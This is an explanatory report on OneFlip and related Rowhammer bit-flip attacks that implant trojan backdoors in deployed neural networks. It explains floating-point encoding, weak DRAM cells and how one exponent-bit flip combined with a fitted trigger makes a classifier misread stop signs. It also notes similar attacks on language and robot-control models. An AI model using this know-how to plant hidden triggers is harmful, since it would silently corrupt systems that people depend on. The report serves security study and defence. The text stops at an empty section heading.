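# Single-bit attacks that implant trojans in full-precision neural networks at inference time

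## What is a neural-network trojan, and how can one be added after training?

A neural-network trojan, also called a backdoor, is a hidden behaviour in a trained model. The model works normally on ordinary inputs, but when an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, it gives an answer the attacker chose in advance. Researchers first studied trojans planted during training, for example by adding doctored pictures to the training data. Later attacks added trojans to models already in service by changing their stored numbers. Those attacks needed many changes at once, but *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) showed that changing a single bit can be enough, using a method called OneFlip.

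### How a classifier reaches its answer

OneFlip targets image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into a fixed list of classes, such as types of traffic sign. A modern classifier is a deep neural network, which consists of many layers of simple arithmetic. The numbers it multiplies by are called weights. During training, a program shows the network many labelled pictures and gradually adjusts the weights until the network's answers match the labels. The weights normally stay fixed after that. Inference time is when the trained model is loaded in memory and answering requests.

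All the layers except the last turn a picture's pixels into features, numbers that each indicate how strongly the picture shows a certain pattern. Each number is the output of one internal unit of the network and is called that unit's activation. For each class, the last layer multiplies every activation by a weight and adds up the products to get a score. (Most networks also add a constant for each class, which the example below leaves out.) The class with the highest score is the network's answer.

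Take a toy classifier with two classes, "stop" and "speed limit", and three features. A photograph of a stop sign might produce these activations:

| Feature | Activation | Weight for "stop" | Weight for "speed limit" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red surface | 2.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Eight-sided outline | 1.5 | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| Digits | 0.1 | −0.5 | 0.9 |

The score for "stop" is 2.0 × 0.8 + 1.5 × 0.6 + 0.1 × (−0.5) = 2.45. The score for "speed limit" is 2.0 × 0.3 + 1.5 × (−0.4) + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so the classifier answers "stop". For a photograph of a speed-limit sign, the activations might be 0.9, 0.2 and 2.0. The same weights then give −0.16 for "stop" and 1.99 for "speed limit", so the classifier answers "speed limit".

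Real networks have hundreds of features, and training determines what each one responds to, so they seldom have labels as convenient as these. But the arithmetic of the final layer is the same. Each weight links one feature to one class, so changing a weight alters only that class's score.

### What a trojan does

George Mason University illustrates the danger with a self-driving car that approaches a stop sign, reads it as a speed-limit sign and drives straight through. The trigger is a patch that the attacker adds to the image. Without the patch, the car's classifier recognises stop signs as well as it did before the attack, so the university expects that investigators would probably never find the cause. The experiments used standard image datasets and involved no vehicle. Conference slides by Li and colleagues give the reverse example, in which the trigger makes the classifier read speed-limit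 signs from 20 to 120 km/h as stop signs.

The slides also show that one trigger works for every input. The network assigns any picture with the patch to the attacker's chosen class, whatever the picture shows. Fixed triggers that work on any image date back to the earliest research on trojans, but the university presents this as an advance on earlier work, which it says typically tailored the patch to the image. Some attacks on classifiers do tailor the patch in this way.

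### Trojans planted in training and trojans planted in memory

That research began in 2017 with BadNets, which was the first attack to plant a trojan through the training data, according to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST (2025)). The attack added a small patch to some of the training images and changed their labels to a class the attacker chose. The network learned this association like any other pattern in its data, and afterwards it put every image with the patch into that class. Later versions blended the trigger into the picture or left the labels correct, and one group used physical objects, such as sunglasses and earrings, as triggers to fool face recognition.

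An attacker who works this way needs access to the training data or the training process, and a defender has several chances to detect the trojan. NIST describes methods that search the training set for suspicious examples, try to reconstruct a trigger from the model, or inspect the trained model before its owner deploys it. If the inspection finds a trojan, the owner can try to remove it by pruning the network or training it further. None of these methods is reliable against every design, and NIST calls for more research on stronger ones. With all of them, though, the trojan is already in the data or the trained model when the defender looks.

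An inference-time trojan is added after deployment. The developer trains the model on clean data, tests it, finds nothing wrong and puts it into service. The attacker then changes one or more weights in the memory of the machine that runs it. Checking the training data or inspecting the model before deployment could not have revealed the trojan, because it did not yet exist. Even the model file on disk can remain intact, while the copy in memory, which produces the answers, differs from it. The change can be detected if someone examines the weights again while the model is running.

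Li and colleagues call this a more practical threat than data poisoning because attackers rarely get access to a well-guarded training facility. But the attacker must know the model's exact weights and run a program on the same physical machine, so which attack is easier depends on the target. The attacker must also be able to alter another program's memory, which computers are designed to prevent. The usual proposal is to exploit a weakness in the memory chips.

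### Weights as electric charge

The main memory of almost every modern computer consists of DRAM (dynamic random-access memory) chips. DRAM stores each binary digit, or bit, in a separate cell, which has a tiny capacitor that holds electric charge and a transistor that controls access to it. The capacitor represents one binary value when charged and the other when discharged. A 32-bit weight occupies 32 cells.

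The cells lie in a grid. Each row has a shared wire, the wordline, and raising its voltage connects the row's capacitors to circuits that read their charge and write it back. In the 2-gigabyte memory that *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them* (Kim, Daly and colleagues, 2014) uses as an example, a row holds 8 kilobytes, enough for 2,048 32-bit weights. Charge also leaks out of the capacitors on its own, so the memory controller has to restore it in every row, at least once every 64 milliseconds for the DDR3 memory of that period.

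Rowhammer is a fault in this arrangement. When a row opens and closes many times in quick succession, the voltage swings on its wordline disturb the charge in neighbouring rows. Some cells there can gain or lose enough charge before the next refresh to read as the opposite value. This bit flip changes a stored 0 to a 1, or a 1 to a 0, without any program writing to that row.

The industry knew of the problem by 2012, when Intel filed patent applications on it. Kim and colleagues published the first scientific analysis in 2014. They tested 129 memory modules from the three major manufacturers and produced errors in 110 of them, including every module made in 2012 or 2013. Only a small minority of cells were vulnerable, about one in 1,700 in the worst case.

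Kim and colleagues did not examine individual devices within the chips and could only hypothesize about the cause. Later studies have explained much of the physics. According to *Demystifying DRAM Read Disturbance* (2026), small defects in the silicon near a wordline capture electrons while the wordline's voltage is high and release them when it drops. Some of these electrons drift into a cell in the neighbouring row and turn a 1 into a 0. Where the wordline passes on the other side of a cell, its electric field pulls electrons out of the cell, and some never return, which can turn a 0 into a 1. Flips in both directions occur in real chips. Cells also vary widely in how easily they fail. In *A Principled Architecture-Level Error Model*, Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026) attribute the earliest failures to a few cells that happen to sit beside an especially efficient defect, while most cells withstand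 far more disturbance.

Memory chips have become more vulnerable as their cells have shrunk. *Retrospective* (Mutlu, 2023), by the senior author of the 2014 paper, reports that the most fragile chips in 2014 needed about 139,000 accesses to a row before a neighbouring row failed. By 2023, the newest chips needed only around 10,000 without countermeasures. Luo and colleagues still describe chips as growing more vulnerable with each reduction in size. Manufacturers have added various protections, and some computers use error-correcting memory (ECC), which stores extra check bits to detect or repair small errors.

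Rowhammer is a security problem because it breaks memory isolation, the rule that one program's use of memory must not change another program's data. Kim and colleagues caused bit flips with a program that had no special privileges, and predicted that others could turn the effect into an attack. Attacks followed from 2015 onwards, including several listed by Mutlu that ruin a machine-learning model's accuracy by damaging its weights. Implanting a trojan takes more care because the model has to keep working.

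### How 32 bits encode a weight

What a bit flip does to a weight depends on how the computer writes the number down. A full-precision model stores each weight as a 32-bit floating-point number. The format belongs to a standard called IEEE 754, which virtually all mainstream computers have followed since the 1980s, as NVIDIA's *Floating Point and IEEE 754* (2026) notes. It resembles scientific notation, with powers of two in place of powers of ten, and divides the 32 bits into three fields:

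| Field | Number of bits | What it encodes |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | 1 | 0 for a positive number, 1 for a negative one |
| Exponent | 8 | The power of two, with 127 added |
| Fraction | 23 | The part of the multiplier after the leading 1 |

The value of the number is then

value = (−1)^sign × 2^(exponent − 127) × (1 + fraction)

The format adds 127 to the exponent so that the field can express negative powers, and hence small numbers, without a sign of its own. The 1 in the last bracket takes up no storage, because every ordinary number in this notation begins with it. (Exponent fields of all zeros or all ones are exceptions, reserved for special cases such as zero and infinity.)

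NVIDIA uses the example of −192, which equals −1 × 2⁷ × 1.5, so the sign bit is 1, the exponent field holds 7 + 127 = 134, and the fraction is 0.5. Li and colleagues use a more typical weight, 0.75, which equals 2⁻¹ × 1.5. Its sign bit is 0, its exponent field holds 126 (01111110 in binary), and its fraction is also 0.5. Most weights in trained networks lie between −1 and 1, so most of their exponent fields hold values below 127.

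A quantized model stores its weights as small integers, usually 8 bits long. An 8-bit integer can take only 256 values, from −128 to 127, and the software multiplies it by a scale factor that many weights share. With a scale factor of 1/128, the integer 96 represents a weight of 0.75. An 8-bit model takes up a quarter of the memory of a full-precision one and runs faster, which suits phones and other small devices. Full-precision weights can represent smaller differences and a far wider range of values, and developers tend to prefer them where accuracy matters most and memory is plentiful.

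Bit flips also affect the two formats differently. Each bit of an integer represents a fixed power of two, so a flip adds or subtracts a known amount, and with the scale factor above it changes a weight by at most 1. In a floating-point number, the effect depends on which field the bit is in. A flip in the fraction changes the weight slightly, while a flip in the exponent multiplies or divides it by a factor that ranges from two to an extremely large number. Methods for finding useful flips in quantized models therefore do not carry over easily to full-precision models, which also have four times as many bits to search.

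### Measuring a trojan

Researchers judge a trojan by two measures. The attack success rate is the share of trigger-carrying test inputs that the altered model assigns to the attacker's chosen class. The clean-accuracy loss is how much the alteration lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs. If a model classified 9,000 of 10,000 ordinary test images correctly before the change and 8,994 after it, the loss is 0.06 percentage points.

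Attack success rate and clean-accuracy loss need to be read together. A broken model that answers "speed limit" to everything has an attack success rate of 100%, but its owner would soon notice. An untouched model has no clean-accuracy loss, but its attack success rate may still be above zero if some of the test images already belong to the chosen class. The attack success rate also measures only how the model behaves once the bit has changed, not how often an attacker would manage to change it in hardware.

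Li and colleagues report that OneFlip, which flips one bit in a full-precision model, had an average attack success rate of 99.6% across four image datasets and reduced clean accuracy by an average of 0.06 percentage points. A second paper, *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* (Li et al., 2025), found that flipping one bit can also be enough in quantized models, with an average attack success rate of 98.9% and, on average, no measurable loss of clean accuracy.

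## How did the number of altered bits fall from hundreds to one?

Researchers first altered weights in memory to damage models, and later to plant trojans in them. By 2019 they could wreck a full-precision model by flipping one bit. The first trojans planted this way needed dozens or hundreds of flips, and nobody reported one that needed a single flip until 2025.

### Attacks that only ruin accuracy

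Neural networks can withstand much random damage. In one early experiment, random errors in 2,600 of a classifier's 2.5 million weights lowered its accuracy by no more than 5%. Hong, Frigo and colleagues (2019) cite that result in *Terminal Brain Damage* and study damage that an attacker chooses. They flipped bits one at a time in 19 full-precision image classifiers and measured the accuracy after each flip. In almost every model, 40 to 50% of the weights contained a bit whose flip alone cut accuracy by more than 10%. Most models had at least one weight where a single flip cut accuracy by over 90%. The attacker does not need to be involved in training the model.

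Quantized models were much less vulnerable. When Hong and colleagues stored one small model's weights as 8-bit integers, the share of vulnerable weights fell from 49% to zero.

Rakin, He and Fan (2019), in *Bit-Flip Attack*, considered full-precision models too easy to attack. In their simulation, flipping one exponent bit of a randomly chosen weight disabled ResNet-18, a widely used 18-layer classifier, while 100 random flips in the quantized version lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. They therefore attacked quantized models, again without access to training. Flipping 13 carefully chosen bits out of 93 million reduced accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, from 69.8% to 0.1%, the level of random guessing.

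Quantized models were also the natural choice in practice because the small devices that run them often lack data integrity checks. Most later trojan research kept to quantized models.

### The first trojans made of bit flips

The same three researchers then developed *TBT* (2019), the first attack to plant a trojan in a deployed model by flipping bits. It targets quantized models, and the attacker has to know the model's weights but takes no part in its training. Later attacks mostly kept these conditions and tried to improve the results.

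How many flips TBT needs depends heavily on the model. Roy, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ROBBIN*, give a figure of 84 for ResNet-20, a small classifier, on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 tiny photographs in ten classes. Ahmed, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Deep-TROJ*, give 413 for the larger ResNet-18 on the same photographs. For a vision transformer, a newer type of classifier that processes a picture as a series of patches, they give 1,650. (They count steps of the attack, which for TBT presumably means single flips.)

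ProFlip, which Chen, Fu and colleagues published in 2021, aimed to reduce the number of flips. According to Ahmed and colleagues, it needed only 12 on ResNet-18 and had a higher attack success rate than TBT (97.9% against 93.4%). The number therefore fell from hundreds to about ten for some classifiers, but it barely fell for others, such as the vision transformer, where ProFlip still needed 1,380 flips.

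Earlier triggers were conspicuous squares, and a simple program could tell pictures with TBT's trigger from clean ones 98% of the time. *Hardly Perceptible Trojan Attack against Neural Networks with Bit Flips* (Bai, Gao and colleagues, 2022) introduced HPT, an attack that used a much fainter trigger while keeping the number of flips low. It reached a 95% success rate on ImageNet with 10 flips among the 88 million bits of a quantized ResNet-18.

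Zheng, Lou and Jiang designed TrojViT for vision transformers. It took 880 steps in Ahmed and colleagues' comparison, about half as many as TBT, and succeeded on 99.96% of inputs with the trigger.

Ahmed and colleagues report a far lower number for Deep-TROJ, with five changes to the same transformer giving a success rate of 100%, but they count changed memory addresses rather than bits. Each address points to a block of 128 weights. Changing an address makes the computer read a different block, so five changes can replace 640 weights. Li and colleagues put the number of flipped bits at around 100, which is not far from the 80 bits in five 16-bit addresses.

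Much of this work was simulated in software, where a researcher can change any bit. In *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models*, Tol, Islam and colleagues (2021) called such simulations "often unrealistic" and carried out what they describe as the first complete attack of this kind on real hardware. They flipped 10 of the 2.2 million bits in a quantized ResNet-20. The trojan worked on 92% of inputs with the trigger, and the model still classified over 89% of ordinary test images correctly.

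### Why fewer flips make an attack more practical

In real memory, an attacker has far fewer bits to choose from. Rowhammer flips only weak cells, and Roy and colleagues put the share of weak cells at 0.05%, close to Kim and colleagues' worst case. Small manufacturing differences determine where these cells are, so their locations differ even between chips of the same model. Within one chip the locations stay the same, and Li and colleagues found that the same cells still failed after they restarted their test machines.

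The direction of the flip also matters, because a cell that can only change from 1 to 0 is useless to an attacker who needs a 0 to become a 1. *DeepHammer* (2020), another attack on accuracy, therefore considers a bit only if the memory has a weak cell with the right position and direction, however much damage flipping that bit would do.

Each extra bit that an attack must flip in the same page of memory makes a suitable page much harder to find. Computers usually manage memory in pages of 4 kilobytes. For a rough calculation, suppose that one cell in 2,000 is weak, that the weak cells lie at random, and that half of them fail in each direction. A page then has a 1 in 4,000 chance of being able to flip one particular bit of the data it holds. A computer with 16 gigabytes of memory has about 4.2 million pages, so roughly 1,000 of them would be suitable. If the attack needs two particular flips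 in the same page, the chance falls to 1 in 16 million, and the computer probably has no suitable page. For three flips, the chance is 1 in 64 billion. Real weak cells are less evenly spread, and many chips have far fewer of them, but each extra flip still reduces the chance many times over.

Flips in separate pages are easier to obtain, because each page has to match only one bit. Tol and colleagues designed their attack around this limit, but TBT concentrates its changes in the final layer. In ResNet-18 for ten classes, that layer has 5,120 weights, which take up 5 kilobytes at 8 bits each, so hundreds of flips would have to fall within two or three pages. In *One-bit Flip is All You Need*, Dong, Qiu and colleagues (2023) considered this infeasible, because the best tools they knew of could flip only one bit in every 4 kilobytes.

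Hammering a row can also flip weak cells other than the intended one, and a single unwanted flip in an exponent can ruin a full-precision model. This risk grows with the number of places an attacker has to hammer.

Researchers disagree about how much it helps an attacker to need only one flip. *TBT* held that an attacker who has mapped a memory's weak cells can flip any single bit. Roy and colleagues reply that even one chosen flip may be impossible on a given chip, and that published results usually reflect one favourable outcome on one device. Their own competing method, ROBBIN, accounts for all the flips that a particular chip produces instead of minimising their number. Its success rate was close to 90% on three different memory chips, with clean accuracy above 83%. ROBBIN is more consistent across hardware, but its success rate is lower than the best few-flip attacks achieve in software.

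### Two near misses

Dong and colleagues came close to a one-bit trojan in 2023. In their attack, TBA, the attacker trains the model, or influences its training, so that a small change turns it into a harmful version. The attacker could be an employee of the developer or someone who uploads models to a public collection. The victim receives a quantized model that behaves normally and passes inspection. Once it is deployed, the attacker needs to flip only about one bit on average to activate the harmful behaviour.

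That behaviour is much narrower than a trojan's. The altered model misclassifies one picture, which the attacker chose in advance, and still classifies others correctly. Dong and colleagues consider this an advantage because the attacker never has to add a suspicious pattern to an input. Li and colleagues consider trojans the greater threat because a trigger works on any picture. A flip that affects a single photograph is of little use to an attacker who wants a car to misread stop signs in general. TBA also requires access to training, unlike other attacks on memory.

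DeepVenom (Cai, Chowdhuryy and colleagues, 2024) plants a trojan in a full-precision model, but the attacker has to flip the bits while the owner is fine-tuning the model, that is, training an existing model a little further for a new task. When Li and colleagues tried it on four models, it needed between 21 and 39 flips on average. The owner might also find the trojan when testing the finished model.

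### One-bit trojans

OneFlip, which Li and colleagues presented at the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2025, avoids the limitations of both attacks. Their slides describe the tens or hundreds of flips in earlier attacks as infeasible. Calculations based on weak cells support that claim for hundreds of flips, but it is too strong for tens, since Tol and colleagues had achieved ten flips on real hardware four years earlier.

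Li et al. presented SOLEFLIP, a counterpart to OneFlip for quantized models, at the International Conference on Computer Vision the same year. Three of the five researchers who developed OneFlip also worked on SOLEFLIP. The team tested it on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. Like OneFlip, it works at inference time, and its average success rate of 98.9% is slightly lower than OneFlip's.

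This is consistent with Hong and colleagues' finding that no weight in their quantized model was vulnerable to a single flip. They were looking for flips that ruined accuracy, which a trojan must leave intact. A weight whose flip doesn't ruin accuracy can still be useful to an attacker who also controls a trigger.

### Single flips that merely break a model

Several other papers with "one bit" or "single bit" in their titles describe attacks that do not plant trojans. *Yes, One-Bit-Flip Matters!* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024), by a different group from the one behind OneFlip, presents an attack called FrameFlip. It changes one bit in program code that the major machine-learning frameworks share and does not change the model's weights. Any model that relies on this code then does no better than guessing. The attack worked with four network designs on four image datasets.

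Levy, Benedek and Sharif (2024), in *Impactful Bit-Flip Search on Full-precision Models*, again attacked the weights of full-precision classifiers. Two models that read handwritten digits lost more than 80% of their accuracy after one flip, but such a flip produces a conspicuously large weight. When the researchers required every altered weight to stay within the model's original range of values, one flip had no effect, and comparable damage took 70 to 140 flips.

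Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2025) showed in *SBFA* that one flip can be enough in language models even with that restriction. They tested seven models with 1.7 to 14 billion weights on exam questions and on judging whether a text is positive or negative. In a 16-bit floating-point format, a single flip always pushed accuracy below guessing level. With flips confined to 8-bit integer weights, one was enough in 11 of 14 cases, and the others took up to seven. One model's accuracy on the exam questions fell from 77% to zero.

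None of these attacks has a trigger, so the damage appears on ordinary inputs. *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs* (2026) adds that lost accuracy does not fully describe a flip's effect on a language model. It, too, treats single flips as especially realistic because they may be easier to produce than multiple flips.

Researchers have meanwhile extended bit-flip trojans beyond image classifiers. *FlipVLA* (2026) reports them in two models that control robots, with an object in the scene as the trigger. The success rate was between 90% and 100%, and performance on ordinary tasks fell by at most 1.5 percentage points.

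### Was OneFlip the first?

Li and colleagues make two claims for OneFlip: that it is the first inference-time trojan to need only one flip, and the first to work on full-precision models. The attacks before and around it compare as follows:

| Attack | Aim | Target | Access to training | Reported changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Lower accuracy | Full-precision | No | 1 |
| Rakin and colleagues | Lower accuracy | Quantized | No | 13 |
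| TBT | Trojan | Quantized | No | 84 to 1,650 |
| ProFlip | Trojan | Quantized | No | 12 to 1,380 |
| Tol and colleagues | Trojan | Quantized | No | 10 |
| HPT | Trojan | Quantized | No | 10 |
| TrojViT | Trojan | Quantized | No | 880 |
| TBA | Misread one chosen input | Quantized | Yes | About 1 |
| Deep-TROJ | Trojan | Quantized | No | 5 addresses |
| DeepVenom | Trojan | Full-precision | Acts during fine-tuning | 21 to 39 |
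| FrameFlip | Lower accuracy | Shared program code | No | 1 |
| OneFlip | Trojan | Full-precision | No | 1 |
| SOLEFLIP | Trojan | Quantized | No | 1 |
| SBFA | Lower accuracy | Both kinds | No | 1, sometimes up to 7 |

The bit counts come from different models, so they are only roughly comparable, but no earlier attack in the table matches OneFlip in every column. Both claims are consistent with the table, but only with their qualifications. DeepVenom had already planted trojans in full-precision models, so OneFlip is only the first inference-time attack to do so.

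The closest precedent for the single flip is a side experiment by Hong and colleagues, whose work Li and colleagues group with attacks on accuracy. In 2019 they looked for single flips that would make a full-precision model put one chosen picture in a chosen class while losing less than 5% of its accuracy. They found many, including 8,000 weights in one CIFAR-10 classifier where a single flip could make the model misclassify a picture of one particular class as another. The attacker doesn't need to take part in training, so the experiment is closer to OneFlip than TBA is, but it has no trigger that works on pictures the attacker has never seen.

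Roy and colleagues, who have no stake in whether OneFlip was first, also say it needs to alter only one bit. OneFlip is the only one of the four earlier attacks in their comparison that they list for full-precision models.

The summary of SOLEFLIP in the proceedings describes it as the first one-bit-flip backdoor attack "on quantized models", which is compatible with OneFlip's claim. The summary on the conference website omits those words and calls it "the first one-bit-flip backdoor attack", which would conflict with OneFlip's claim.

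## Why can one bit be enough in a full-precision model?

A single bit flip can double a weight in a full-precision model. On ordinary pictures, the doubled weight adds so little to its class's score that the classifier's predictions hardly change. But the attacker can alter a picture so that the activation multiplied by this weight becomes very large, and the weight then contributes more to the score than everything else combined.

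### What each kind of flip does to a weight

Li and colleagues use the weight 0.75 to show how much depends on which bit changes. Four different flips turn it into four very different numbers:

| Flipped bit | Stored number | New weight |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2^(126 − 127) × 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Sign bit | −2^(126 − 127) × 1.5 | −0.75 |
| A fraction bit | 2^(126 − 127) × 1.75 | 0.875 |
| A low exponent bit | 2^(127 − 127) × 1.5 | 1.5 |
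| The top exponent bit | 2^(254 − 127) × 1.5 | about 2.5 × 10³⁸ |

A sign flip reverses the weight's effect but does not make it larger. A fraction flip does not change the power of two, so a weight between 0.5 and 1 stays in that range. The fraction flip in the table raises 0.75 by a sixth, while a flip of the lowest fraction bit would change it by only about 0.00000006. In *RangeGuard*, a proposal for protecting memory, Ko, Yeon and colleagues (2026) show that a fraction flip changes any number by at most half its size.

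Flipping the lowest exponent bit of a weight multiplies or divides the weight by 2. For each higher exponent bit, the factor is the square of the one before, so it rises to 4, 16 and 256, and reaches 2^128, or about 3 × 10³⁸, for the top bit. Ko and colleagues work with a 16-bit format that has the same exponent field as the 32-bit one. Changing an exponent bit from 0 to 1 enlarges the weight, while changing it from 1 to 0 shrinks the weight towards zero and so can never change it by more than its own size.

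The sign and fraction take up 24 of the 32 bits, so three quarters of all possible flips can increase a weight's magnitude by at most half. In *On the Effect of Bit-Level Parameter Perturbations in Machine Learning*, Raghapur and Stamp (2026) show that the fraction matters little to the accuracy of two simple models that detect Android malware. They flipped the lowest bit of every number in the models, then the lowest two bits, and so on up to 30. Accuracy held until more than 20 bits of each number had changed, and fell sharply beyond about 23 to 25. The fraction has 23 bits, so the damage began roughly where the flips reached the exponent.

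### Why the top exponent bit ruins a model

Suppose the weight of 0.75 belongs to the final layer and an ordinary picture gives it an activation of 0.1. Flipping the top exponent bit raises their product to about 2.5 × 10³⁷, while the other classes' scores are probably in single or double figures. The model then predicts the same class for every picture that produces any activation there. If the activation is above about 1.3, the product is too large for the format and the computer records it as infinity.

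Hong and colleagues found that flipping the top exponent bit caused most of the damage in their experiments. In the five models where they compared flips in both directions, every flip that cut accuracy by more than 10% changed a 0 to a 1. Only about half of the weights in a typical model were vulnerable. They attribute this to the fact that many networks replace negative activations with zero, so an enormous negative weight in an inner layer often only switches off one unit. When they retrained one model with a function that lets negative values through, the vulnerable share rose from 50% to 99%. The final layer has no such step after it, and negative weights there were vulnerable too.

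Ko and colleagues compared bit positions by injecting random errors into one position at a time in a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B. Errors in sign and fraction bits had no significant effect until they reached about one bit in 100,000. Exponent errors caused some failures at about one bit in a trillion, a rate so low that most runs contained no flipped bit. They report similar trends for the other models they tested, including an image classifier, although language models were more fragile overall.

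This kind of damage is useless for a trojan, because the owner would notice it at once. But the weight still has to grow, and most weights lie between −1 and 1. Flipping a lower exponent bit can increase a positive weight below 1, but the result is always less than 2. Flipping the top exponent bit turns even a weight of one millionth into about 3 × 10³². One flip can therefore produce a weight of 1.5 or an astronomically large one, but in practice it cannot produce a weight of 10. Slides by Li and colleagues likewise explain that a fraction flip changes the weight too little, while a flip of the top exponent bit makes the model malfunction entirely. OneFlip relies on the moderate change produced by flipping a lower exponent bit.

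### Why ordinary pictures are still classified correctly

The effect of the flip on the score of the weight's class is easy to calculate:

change in score = change in weight × activation

If the weight rises from 0.75 to 1.5 and the activation is 0.1, the score of the attacker's chosen class rises by 0.075. The label of a picture from another class changes only if that class was ahead of the chosen one by less than 0.075. Pictures that belong to the chosen class are, if anything, slightly more likely to be labeled correctly.

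Each class score is also a sum of many such products. The final layer of the ResNet-18 classifier that Li and colleagues attacked has 512 activations, so each of the ten class scores sums 512 products, and the altered weight affects only one of them. Training spreads the evidence for a class over many features, so the classifier rarely depends on any single one.

Researchers often attribute this tolerance to overparameterization, meaning that neural networks have many more weights than their task requires. Raghapur and Stamp found evidence of this redundancy when they compared neural networks with older, more compact kinds of model. A larger share of the neural networks' stored bits could be overwritten without a significant loss of accuracy. The experiment used small networks and malware data, so it supports the general idea but doesn't provide a figure for image classifiers.

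Li and colleagues tested the idea on ResNet-18 with CIFAR-10. They replaced each final-layer weight in turn with a series of values from 1 to 40, measuring accuracy on ordinary test images each time. Many weights could be set as high as 30 with little loss of accuracy, though noticeably fewer could be set to 40. A weight of 1.5 is far below both values.

A weight of 30 can do no harm even when most of the others are below 1, probably because some activations are so close to zero on nearly all pictures outside the chosen class that multiplying them by 30 still gives a small number. This does not hold for every weight. Some features are active on many kinds of picture, and enlarging their weights even moderately lowers accuracy.

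### Why the altered weight needs a trigger

The altered weight has little effect on ordinary pictures because the activation it multiplies is low, so the attack also needs a trigger that raises the activation. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a unit whose activation is 0.1 on an ordinary picture and 10 on a picture with the trigger. With the altered weight of 1.5, the ordinary picture adds 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.15 to the score of the chosen class. The picture with the trigger adds 10 × 1.5 = 15, which is usually enough to make the model pick that class.

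A strong activation has a side effect, however. Every class has its own weight for the same unit, so the trigger raises or lowers all the scores at once. The toy classifier from the beginning of this report shows why the flip is still necessary. Suppose it has a fourth feature, with a weight of 0.8 for "stop" and 0.75 for "speed limit". A photograph of a stop sign gives this feature an activation of 0.1, and the trigger raises it to 10 without affecting the other three features. The attacker's flip changes the weight for "speed limit" to 1.5. The scores are then:

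| Model | Trigger | Score for "stop" | Score for "speed limit" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | No | 2.53 | 0.17 | Stop |
| Altered | No | 2.53 | 0.24 | Stop |
| Original | Yes | 10.45 | 7.59 | Stop |
| Altered | Yes | 10.45 | 15.09 | Speed limit |

The trigger alone raises both scores by similar amounts, and "stop" remains ahead. The flip alone raises the score for "speed limit" by less than 0.1. The answer changes only when the two are combined. Li and colleagues also tested the flip and the trigger separately on real models, and neither had much effect.

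The larger the activation becomes, the less the other features matter. Eventually the classifier predicts the class with the largest weight for that feature, whatever the picture shows. In the original toy classifier, that class is "stop", because 0.8 is larger than 0.75. After the flip, it is "speed limit". The flip changes the prediction once the fourth activation exceeds about 3.4, far above its ordinary value of 0.1. A moderate increase in the weight is therefore enough, as long as it makes the weight clearly larger than the other classes' weights for the same feature.

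It also explains how one trigger can work on many different pictures. The trigger only needs to produce one strong activation, which the final layer turns into a high score for the target class, so the trigger does not need to make a stop sign look like a speed-limit sign.

In principle, an attacker could reach the same score of 15 with a weight of 10 and an activation of 1.5. Li and colleagues note that the larger weight would affect only the chosen class, and that the trigger could be fainter because it would not have to produce such a strong activation. They rejected the idea because the number format normally prevents a single bit flip from turning a weight below 1 into 10. The attack therefore relies more on the trigger than on the weight to raise the score.

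Many earlier attacks chose a trigger first and then searched for bits to suit it, whereas OneFlip chooses the weight first and fits the trigger to it. An attacker who flips dozens of bits can adjust many weights until the model responds to a given pattern, but with only one flip, a pattern chosen in advance might hardly activate the altered weight.

### Why methods for integer weights work badly here

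A single flip can't change the weight 0.75 nearly as much in a quantized model, where it is stored as the integer 96 with a scale factor of 1/128. *SANAI* (2026), a proposed defence for quantized models, points out that flipping the sign bit causes the largest change, moving the integer by 128, or half the format's range. The eight possible flips turn 0.75 into values between −0.25 and 0.875, so none of them even doubles the weight.

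Bacellar, Chemudupati and colleagues (2026) quantify this contrast in *From Arithmetic to Logic* by calculating the expected error when bits flip at random. In integer weights, the error is additive and bounded, and its variance is the same for every weight of a given bit width. In floating-point weights, the error from flips in the fraction bits is also bounded, but an exponent flip multiplies the weight. Exponent errors therefore dominate the total, and their size depends on which bits of a particular weight are already 1. Bacellar and colleagues conclude that floating-point weights are the most fragile of the formats they compared.

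That difference makes it harder to search for a useful flip. Many methods for quantized models begin with the gradient, which measures how the model's output responds to a very small change in a weight. The gradient is a reasonable guide when a flip can change the weight only by a limited amount, but a much poorer one when one bit changes the weight by less than a millionth and another multiplies it by 10³⁸. Guo and colleagues found that gradient-based searches on the floating-point weights of language models can need more flips than expected or end in numerical errors. When Li and colleagues adapted two methods designed for quantized models, both needed thousands of flips.

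Hardware experiments also suggest that the exponent is the weak spot, though they corrupted far more than a single bit. Breier, Kučerák and Hou (2026), in *The Weight of a Bit*, stored four image classifiers in a memory chip and exposed it to an electromagnetic pulse, which corrupted about 6 to 8% of the bits. The floating-point versions lost almost all their accuracy. In one of them, the weights ranged from about −1 to 0.8 before the pulse and covered nearly the whole range of the 32-bit format afterwards. About 1.3% of the 32-bit weights became "not a number", a special value that spreads through any calculation that uses it. The 8-bit version of the largest network, VGG-11, still classified around 70% of the pictures correctly, roughly as many as before.

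Quantized models store most of their numbers as integers but usually keep a few, such as the scale factors, at higher precision. Bacellar and colleagues warn that a flip in a shared scale factor can distort a whole layer, although a random flip is unlikely to land there. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (2026) compares single random flips in the two kinds of numbers. In ResNet-18, flips in the high-precision numbers lowered accuracy by a median of 75 percentage points, while the median drop for flips in the integer weights was zero.

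Integer weights are still vulnerable to trojans despite a median of zero. Li et al. designed a separate method for them, SOLEFLIP, which also needs only one bit flip.

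## What did the experiments find?

OneFlip's near-perfect averages come from software tests, and there is much less evidence from real memory. Li and colleagues do not report how many of their attacks physically flipped a bit. When a rival team tried the method on three memory modules, unwanted flips often damaged the model.

### Datasets, models and machines

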